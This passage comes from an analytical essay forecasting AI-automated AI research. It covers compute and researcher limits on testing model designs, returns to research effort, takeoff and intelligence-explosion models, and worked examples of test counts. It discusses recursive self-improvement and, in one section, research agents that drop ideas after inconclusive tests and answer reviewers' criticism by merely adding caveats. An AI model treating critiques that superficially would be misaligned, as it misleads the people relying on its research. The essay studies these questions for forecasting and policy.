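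His model also shows why a pause may postpone tests without reducing their number. The supply of computing keeps growing during the pause, so if it doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can carry out the same research programme with an eighth of its computing instead of half.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Developers can avoid many full-length rounds by improving a model they already have. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, can change what the model does without repeating the months of work before it. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as one way to avoid long training runs. Another is more efficient training, which lets a developer reach a given capability with a shorter run.

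There is good evidence that this works. o1 probably came from further training of an existing model, and DeepSeek released an improved version of R1 only four months after the original. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry, who found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models. So an estimate that allows one improvement per three-month run would have missed much of the recent progress.

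But post-training changes only part of the design. It lets a developer test new training methods on one model, while a new architecture usually needs training from scratch. Many post-trained models are also only variants, so a burst of releases could add few designs to the count.

The rounds may not stay short either. The largest run that OpenAI held back in August was a reinforcement-learning run, so developers already do some post-training at a scale that needs its own planning and safety checks. Returns could also fall if the underlying model stays the same. Ord expects this of very short loops, such as an agent repeatedly rewriting its own scaffold. He thinks such an agent might improve somewhat but is very unlikely to go far without a change to the model. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far post-training can go.

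For now, a forecaster can guess separate round times for architectures and for post-training methods. Ord proposes that governments require frontier developers to report both times, which would replace the guesses with measurements.

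## Judging how much of the testing AI systems can do

However short a round of testing is, somebody has to propose each design, write its code and interpret the result. AI systems that take over this work will increase the number of designs tested only if people are scarcer than computing power.

Whether researchers or computing limits the number of tests depends on the size of each test. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 researchers, each running one small-scale test at a time, and a test takes 5.5 days from proposal to decision. They can run about 130,000 tests a year. OpenAI's R&D computing at the end of 2025, about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP a year, would allow 8 × 10^22 FLOP for each test, or 0.017% of the estimated training computing for Grok 4. Computing is the limit only if tests are larger than this; otherwise the number of researchers is. If other work leaves researchers time for only a tenth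 as many tests, the threshold rises to 0.17%.

### Figures from inside the laboratories

At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This share is a poor measure of how many more designs the company can test. One guess, in a post on the Redwood Research blog, is that even a 90% share makes engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very little value. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

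Anthropic's research automation index comes closer to what a forecaster needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided its model R&D into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has started choosing designs or has mainly taken over the coding.

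Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process, gives a rough idea of what such a share is worth. If AI did its part in no time at all,

speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

If AI did 26% of the work, research would go 1.35 times as fast. It would go five times as fast at 80% and a hundred times as fast at 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The calculation leaves out the help AI could give with tasks that people still lead, and that help could be considerable.

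Estimates of the total effect are higher. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff reported about fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. The website Globaia reports that METR, assessing Anthropic from outside, put the increase in progress there at about twofold in October 2026, but warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

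OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the system still takes up a good deal of its supervisors' time. It also takes up chips, and Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

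### Two unpublished research questions

Most of these figures come from companies or their staff, and they mainly measure well-defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model that works on tables of data could detect that the data had changed in character. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and graphics chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

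The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one two points out of six and the other one point.

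Most of the problems came from poor judgment. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but dropped the most ambitious ones after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent on the persona question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the runs, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

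This result makes counting tested designs more awkward than a plain failure would. An agent that works this way could test and discard a thousand designs in a month, and all of them would count as tested, even though many of the rejections would mean very little.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models have since been overtaken, and the group plans to test newer ones. There is some evidence that AI judgment is improving on single decisions. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on AI research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. However, choosing a good next step is easier than noticing, several days into a project, that the whole project needs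 a different approach.

### Hundreds of trials without supervision

Agents do much better when a computer can score every attempt. In *Autoresearch* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent repeatedly change the training code of a small transformer and measure each version against a fixed target. A team at Anthropic set parallel agents to work on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This setup is a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The agents beat human researchers in a limited comparison. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches through programs in a similar way, found changes that cut the time to train a language model by 1%.

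The largest automated research projects already run thousands of tests, as the claim requires. ASI-ARCH tested 1,773 architectures, and Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Small-scale tests suit agents well because the score is a loss or a benchmark result, which needs no human judge. Current systems can therefore already remove much of the limit that human labour places on very small tests.

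AI systems are less dependable when something breaks in an unfamiliar way. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. At least for now, a large-scale test that fails halfway would still need a person to debug it.

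### Whether researchers can replace computing

A human-level system could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day with the computing power it has for running models. In one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens represent one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

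Sharing 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP a year among 20 million researchers would give each only about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, enough for one test a year at a millionth of the size of Grok 4. Anthropic also expects computing to be the only remaining limit on the pace in its scenario of full self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

How badly this would slow research depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, whereas if σ is below 1, they are complements and the scarcer one limits output. The table assumes a developer that starts with the two inputs in balance, then adds researchers but no computing.

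| σ | Research output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations of the companies' staff, wages, computing and the price of that computing. They reasoned that if companies use much more computing per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to wages, then computing and researchers must be good substitutes. Their first estimate was 2.58, well above the top row of the table.

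Their second version changed only the input that researchers need, from raw computing to the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research computing divided by the computing in a frontier training run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the bottom row.

The two versions give different results because they measure the price of computing differently. Suppose wages double, a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper, and frontier models need a thousand times as much computing. Relative to wages, a FLOP is now 20 times cheaper, but a frontier-sized experiment is 50 times more expensive. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on computing. In the first version, it is switching to the input that became cheaper, so computing and researchers look like substitutes.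 In the second, it is spending a larger share on an input that became much more expensive, which makes sense only if its researchers can't do without it.

We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they applied the one-to-three ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate isn't very firm either, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently.

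Better data would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing each team gets or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

Even if research labour can replace computing, the number of tested designs may not rise. A researcher with few chips can compensate by thinking harder about which designs to test, so the laboratory makes the same progress with fewer tests. The number rises only if the extra labour reduces the computing each test needs, for example by finding better ways to predict a large model's performance from a tiny one.

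### How better AI speeds up its own improvement

Once AI does the research, each improvement helps it find the next. For example, if researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But each improvement also takes more work to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

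Chan and colleagues write this as an equation. Let A be the efficiency of the software and E the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast the software improves. λ measures how much adding researchers helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

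With fixed chips and fully automated research, the number of researchers is proportional to the efficiency of the software, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. The growth rate stays constant when r is exactly 1 and falls when r is below 1.

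Put another way, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the research input produces one and a half doublings of efficiency, and therefore of AI researchers, which is more than the next doubling of research input requires. If r is 0.7, each doubling of research input produces only part of what the next one requires, and progress gradually slows.

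### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, in work for Epoch AI, estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

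| Doublings since full automation | Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 14 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 16 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 17 | 11 times |

Progress reaches ten times its old pace after about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues say this holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. But r can't stay constant for long, because continuing the table leads to infinite progress after about 19 months. It must fall below 1 at some point, and nobody knows how much progress would come first.

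The time also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which is easy to miss when forecasters quote only r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu's model, like Tadepalli's, doesn't allow values above 1. If r stays at about 1.39, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months with a λ of 1 and 44 months with a λ of 0.5.

Estimates of r itself vary widely, as Tadepalli's comparison of published values shows.

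| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running trained models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The last row is Tadepalli's own estimate and probably the most relevant, because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a developer can afford. All the ranges except the first extend below 1.

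These estimates could be wrong in several ways. Software and computing grew together over the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have needed the bigger machines, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out post-training and better tools for the models, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which could bias the result either way.

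### Diminishing returns

Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, partly on the grounds that good ideas get harder to find. The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In fields as different as computer hardware, farming and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

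Chan and colleagues can reply that r already includes this effect, through β. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. That number grew slowly in the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while Chan and colleagues think an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements. This is a good answer to the general objection, but β may not stay as low as it has been.

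The share of testing that AI systems can do could rise abruptly, because some parts of the work have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a chip kernel that already uses half of what the chip can do, so nobody can make it more than twice as fast. They also describe a system of two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If the two take equal shares of the computing, making the first algorithm a million times better only halves the total. They expect such unevenness to produce growth spurts that stall until AI can also improve the other part. Improvements that a computer can verify with few resources would probably come first, and new architectures later because they take more resources to check. That order would slow the count of new designs, since a faster kernel isn't a new design.

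Tadepalli reaches a related conclusion with a model that separates two kinds of progress. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and it must get cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to be spread across them. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and progress became self-accelerating in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The reduction in running costs was the weaker of the two kinds of progress in 80% of the draws. His model leaves out computing for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for that limit.

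### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × gain in research per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last quantity at 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

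The actual value comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose about 9% per point. The METR survey's range of 1.4 to 2 times implies only 2% to 4% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same period.

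This suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of development. That figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a true fourfold gain would already exceed. But research inputs may have grown faster than they assumed, given the 100-fold rise in coding by AI at OpenAI, and that would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

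Outsiders have few ways to settle this, because no company publishes how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated AI research, and that nearly all the useful information depends on what companies choose to release.

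### Slower loops through chips

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. It can help engineers design better chips, as AlphaChip has done at Google, or help build more of them by automating factories or earning the money to pay for them.

| Loop | What improves | Time before the gain feeds back | Limit on testing that it eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, code, training data | days to months | researchers, and some of the computing per test |
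| Chip design | computing per chip and per dollar | about two years or more | computing |
| Chip production | number of chips | about two years, longer for new factories | computing |

Developers can use better software for the next research task almost immediately, but a better chip design is useful only after the chips are made and installed. On Chan and colleagues' figures, software progress would reach its tenfold pace four months before the chips arrived, even in the 21-month project described earlier, in which AI halves the design time.

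Production also depends on people outside the industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The financial part of this loop is already working, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, though developers still get most of their funds from investors.

The slower loops could matter even if none of the three is strong enough alone. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of all the loops, including software, add up, and progress accelerates by itself once the total passes 1. With a gain of 9% a point, the software loop contributes a little under 0.6. The loops through revenue, chips and data would have to contribute the remaining 0.4 or so, and nobody has yet measured whether they do.

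The difference in speed affects the number of tested designs as much as the total does. Within months, a fast software loop would give developers more AI researchers than they could use, while the computing for tests would come from chips that already existed or were on order. Very small tests could multiply during that time, but full-scale tests would have to wait for the hardware.

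## Combining the estimates in a worked example

A forecaster can estimate how long a lack of hardware would delay full-scale tests by calculating how long one developer would take to test 1,000 designs. If the developer's research computing triples every year, this would take about seven months with tests at 1% of frontier size and about four years with full-scale tests. Every input is an assumption, and some affect the result far more than others.

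### The assumed inputs

The clock starts on the day the first roughly human-level AI works.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Research computing at the start | 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, half the output of a million H100-class chips |
| Frontier training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4 |
| Growth in research computing | none in one version, threefold a year in the other |
| Computing per test | one training run, with no retuning and no failures |
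| Size of a test | fixed for the whole period |
| Supply of designs | the developer never runs short |
| Overlap between designs | none, so every test counts |

By that day, developers will probably have more than a million chips, and frontier runs will probably be larger too. If both grow tenfold, the intervals stay the same, because they depend on the ratio between the first two rows. Here the ratio is 12.6, so the developer can initially run 12.6 full-scale tests a year.

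That is generous because it leaves nothing for the final training runs. The comparable ratio was at most about 9.4 for OpenAI in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assumed only a third.

### From research computing to months

With constant computing, the estimate for 1% tests takes three steps:

computing per test = 0.01 × 5 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

tests per year = 6.3 × 10^27 ÷ 5 × 10^24 = 1,260

interval = 1,000 ÷ 1,260 = 0.79 years, or 9.5 months

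A full-scale test needs a hundred times as much computing, so the same steps give 12.6 tests a year and an interval of 79 years.

Growth makes the sum slightly harder. If research computing starts at R and grows smoothly by a factor of g each year, the total available by time t is R × (g^t − 1) ÷ ln g. Setting this equal to the computing that N tests of size c require gives

t = ln(1 + N × c × ln g ÷ R) ÷ ln g

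For threefold growth, ln g is 1.10. With 1% tests, N × c ÷ R is 0.79, so t is ln(1.87) ÷ 1.10, or 0.57 years (about seven months). With full-scale tests, N × c ÷ R is 79.4, so t is ln(88.2) ÷ 1.10, or 4.1 years.

| Size of test | Tests a year at the start | 1,000 tests, constant computing | 1,000 tests, computing triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12,600 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1% | 1,260 | 9.5 months | 7 months |
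| 10% | 126 | 7.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Full-scale | 12.6 | 79 years | 4.1 years |

For a target of 3,000 designs, with computing tripling, 1% tests take 14 months and full-scale tests 5.1 years.

Growth in computing shortens the full-scale interval so much because the developer runs two thirds of the tests in the last year. By the end it would have 88 times its original computing, or 88 million H100-equivalents. If each H100-equivalent cost $50,000 at first, as at New Carlisle, and computing per dollar improved 30% a year, the last year's purchases would cost about $1.1 trillion. One developer would have to spend more than Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together plan to spend in 2026. Human-level AI might earn that much, but anyone who quotes 4.1 years is assuming that it does.

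The 4.1-year estimate also assumes that frontier runs stay the same size. If they triple every year too, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP will be 1.1% of frontier size by the end of that period, so most of the thousand "full-scale" tests would be small compared with the frontier runs of their time.

### Faster chips after two or three years

Suppose that specialised chips make the whole fleet ten times as fast, on top of the threefold yearly growth. If they arrive after two years, the developer has already run 92 full-scale tests. Its rate then jumps from 113 a year to 1,134 and keeps tripling each year, so the remaining 908 tests take about seven months. All 1,000 tests take 2.6 years, compared with 4.1 without the chips.

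If the chips arrive after three years, the developer has run 298 tests by then and finishes the remaining 702 in just over two months, for a total of 3.2 years. The extra year of waiting delays the result by only about seven months, because the ordinary fleet triples in the meantime.

The specialised chips arrive too late to affect how soon the developer completes 1,000 tests at 1% of frontier size. It reaches that number in seven months, about 17 months before even the earlier chips arrive, and has run about 9,200 tests by the time they do. Only chips already in production at the start of the period could change the seven-month estimate.

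### Loosening the assumptions

A developer would not replace all its chips at once, so suppose it keeps its old ones and buys only specialised chips once they are available. If chips ten times as good as general ones arrive after two years, the full-scale count takes 2.9 years. If they take 30 months to arrive and are by then only 4.3 times as good, the count takes 3.5 years, about seven months less than the 4.1 years it would take with general chips alone.

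Testing slows much more if the designs grow. If each test uses 2.5 times as much computing every year, close to the growth Barnett found in published innovations, the number of tests a developer can run rises only 1.2-fold a year, and a thousand full-scale tests take 15 years. If the computing per test grows threefold a year, as fast as the developer's computing, the interval is 79 years again. The small-scale interval rises only from seven months to nine or nine and a half, because it ends before the tests have grown much.

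The arithmetic so far also assumes that chips never sit idle between tests. A 1% test takes about 14.5 days to train on 10,000 chips, so half a million research chips can run 50 tests at once and complete a thousand tests in 20 rounds. If proposing, coding and deciding leave the chips idle for five days each round, the 20 rounds take nearly 13 months instead of 9.5. If computing power triples yearly and the extra chips go into larger rounds, the developer finishes after 14 rounds, or nine months, but has six fewer chances to learn from earlier results. Five days may also be optimistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers need a long time to find out whether an algorithmic change really improved a model.

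The number of researchers may limit testing more than the number of chips. A 1% test costs about $7 million, so a developer is unlikely to let one researcher run it alone. Suppose a team of ten spends two months on each test. Two thousand researchers could then run 1,200 tests a year, just below what the available computing allows at the start. But most researchers at a large developer work on data, products, safety and improving known designs. If only a tenth of them test new designs, the total falls to 120 a year, and a thousand tests take 8.3 years however many chips the developer buys.

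Human-level AI should relax this limit, since it could do the teams' work. If it doubled the number of tests the teams could run each year, the 8.3 years would fall to 2.8. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers as today, which suggests that more research time would still help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that scarce computing and the difficulty of fitting AI into a company's existing work could dampen any acceleration.

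The research share could also change, because it is partly a political choice. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the US government could require developers to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, a tenth of the share assumed here, and a thousand 1% tests would then take 2.1 years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers and finds that a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would cut the research share from 50% to 0.06%. That figure depends on a very high assumed risk of catastrophe, but it shows that competition could account for much of the research share.

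Counting several developers shortens the interval. The five developers whose fleets Epoch AI estimated have a combined 4 × 10^28 FLOP or so a year for R&D, about six times as much as the developer in the example. If none repeated another's work, together they would complete 1,000 tests at 1% of frontier size in about six weeks and 1,000 full-scale tests in 2.4 years.

Some repetition is certain, though. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind the leader advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader:

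follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × gap to the leader, per month

Gan fits this by assuming that the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The fit implies that the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If 81% of the tests at the four smaller developers also repeated known designs, the full-scale count would take 3.2 years. This correction is only rough, because a share of progress isn't a share of tests and nobody has measured either.

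### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one thing in the version where computing triples yearly.

| Change | 1,000 tests at 1% | 1,000 full-scale tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 4.1 years |
| The developer can run only 120 new designs a year | 8.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Research computing is a third of a frontier run a year | 3.2 years | 7.4 years |
| The research share falls from 50% to 5% | 2.1 years | 6.2 years |
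| Research computing is half as large | 11 months | 4.7 years |
| Computing stops growing, or tests grow threefold a year | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| Tests grow 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 15 years |
| Computing doubles yearly | 8 months | 5.8 years |
| Tenfold chips for the whole fleet after two years | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 4.3-fold chips, bought gradually from month 30 | 7 months | 3.5 years |
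| Five developers, four of them mostly copying | 3 months | 3.2 years |
| Five developers, no repetition | 6 weeks | 2.4 years |

The small-scale count depends most on the supply of designs, the initial amount of research computing and the size of each test. Raising the test size from 0.1% to 10% lengthens the interval from four weeks to two years. Growth matters little, so a forecaster's effort is better spent on those three inputs than on chip production.

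The full-scale count, by contrast, is more sensitive to growth rates than to the starting amount of computing. If computing triples yearly and tests stay the same size, a tenfold error in the starting amount changes the answer by only about two years, the time a tenfold increase takes. An error in how fast computing grows relative to the size of tests can change it by decades.

Suppose half of the R&D computing is used for things other than tests, retuning doubles the computing each design needs, and half of the designs repeat others. Together these cut the number of distinct designs tested by a factor of eight. Testing a thousand distinct designs at 1% of frontier size then takes 23 months, even with computing tripling yearly, and testing them at full size takes six years. The seven-month figure is therefore close to a best case for one developer. The small-scale tests would finish just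 before a chip that arrives after two years could help.

### Models of the wider takeoff

In 18 months, the developer in the example would run about 4,800 tests at 1% of frontier size and 48 at full scale. Eighteen months is also a common figure for the whole transition from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Published models of that transition share many of these inputs but don't calculate the number of designs tested, so a forecaster who uses their intervals for that count will make a mistake.

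Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He expresses the difficulty as an increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

effective compute in the largest run = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

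His best guess was that the last 80% of tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20%, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. In a simple version with no help from AI, effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year on average, so the 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. In his full model, extra bottlenecks lengthen this to 12 years, and AI's help with research then cuts it to five. When he varied the uncertain inputs at random, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

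Davidson's model tracks the size of one training run, so it can reach full automation without developers trying many designs. It assumes they improve and enlarge the current kind of system. One of its main routes to a fast takeoff is using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest run, which would reduce the number of designs tested because those chips could no longer run tests. The interval he estimates also ends at roughly human-level AI, which is where the count of tested designs begins. He guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

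According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating his model's inputs moves its date for human-level AI to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's model divides the transition into three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. The group calls this second skill research taste and treats it as the value a developer gets from each experiment. In the model, coding help matters less over time because the computing available for experiments limits what the coders can do. Adding that limit pushed back the group's forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year.

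Progress in this model can therefore speed up without more testing. A researcher with twice the taste learns as much from 500 experiments as another does from 1,000. In the model's median case, improving taste alone isn't enough to sustain acceleration, since each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

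The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing AI, where it runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group gives the figure "for the sake of example" while explaining how assessors might set a limit on risk. Roughly human-level AI, in the sense used here, would probably arrive in the middle of that period, so the time counted from its arrival overlaps with the 18 months but starts later.

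Gan's 2026 papers take the 18 months as an input, which means that they don't confirm it. They add an equation for how a developer's speed depends on its computing. Gan writes it as

pace of capability = productivity of the current AI × (research computing)^0.5

Quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of progress. Productivity rises tenfold over the period as the AI gets better at research, while computing doubles every six months and so grows eightfold. Progress is therefore about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, and half of it comes in the last three months.

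The clearest difference between Gan's equation and a count of designs is the square root. In a count, four times the computing allows four times the tests. With the computing growth in Gan's scenario, the developer in the example would run only a third of its tests in those last three months. His equation also makes delays less sensitive to computing. Gan finds that if a developer halves its research share, the 18 months become 22.1, whereas the 1% count goes from seven months to eleven. By the same equation, a fleet ten times as fast from the first day would cut the 18 months to about eight, but chips that arrived after two years would come after the transition had ended.

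The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and the 18-month estimate is very uncertain. Gan reports that published forecasts from the AI Futures Model have medians of 9 to 18 months for this stretch, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Ord doesn't forecast a date. He asks when capability could grow without limit before a fixed date, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. Economists usually answer with equations in which progress is continuous. Ord models it as a series of separate improvements, each of which takes time:

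capability after the next round = capability now + improvement from this round

date of the nth improvement = sum of the lengths of the first n rounds

He proves that capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the improvements add up to more than any fixed amount. In practice he expects rounds to have a minimum length, in which case growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as the AI approached some limit.

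Each of Ord's rounds is an improvement in the AI system that does the research, while one round of testing can cover 50 designs or 5,000. A developer could test thousands of designs in one of Ord's rounds and adopt only one. It could also go through many of his rounds by rewriting the software around an unchanged model, which would add nothing to the number of designs tested.

Ord also explains why measures of capability are hard to compare. Chess programs improve steadily on the usual rating scale but exponentially on a scale that tracks their odds of winning. Counting designs avoids this problem, since 200 designs are twice as many as 100 on any reasonable scale, but people first have to agree on what counts as a design.

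### Signs that an input is wrong

Most of the inputs have some outward sign that a forecaster can watch.

| Assumption | Where to look | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing triples yearly | capital spending and estimates of chips in use | spending levels off and the stock less than doubles in a year |
| Half of computing goes to research | company filings and new laws | serving customers takes over three quarters, or a law sets a minimum |
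| A 1% test predicts the full-scale result | designs that developers train at several sizes | rankings often change between 1% and 10% |
| Tests stay the same size | computing behind published innovations | it grows as fast as research computing |
| Faster chips arrive on time | first working chips, then MLPerf training results | no working chips eight months before the planned date |
| The developer never runs short of designs | queues for research chips | chips sit idle while teams decide what to try |
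| Every test is of a new design | technical reports on released models | most describe the same architecture and training method |

The eight months come from the illustrative 30-month chip schedule, in which the first chips come back from the factory after 22 months.

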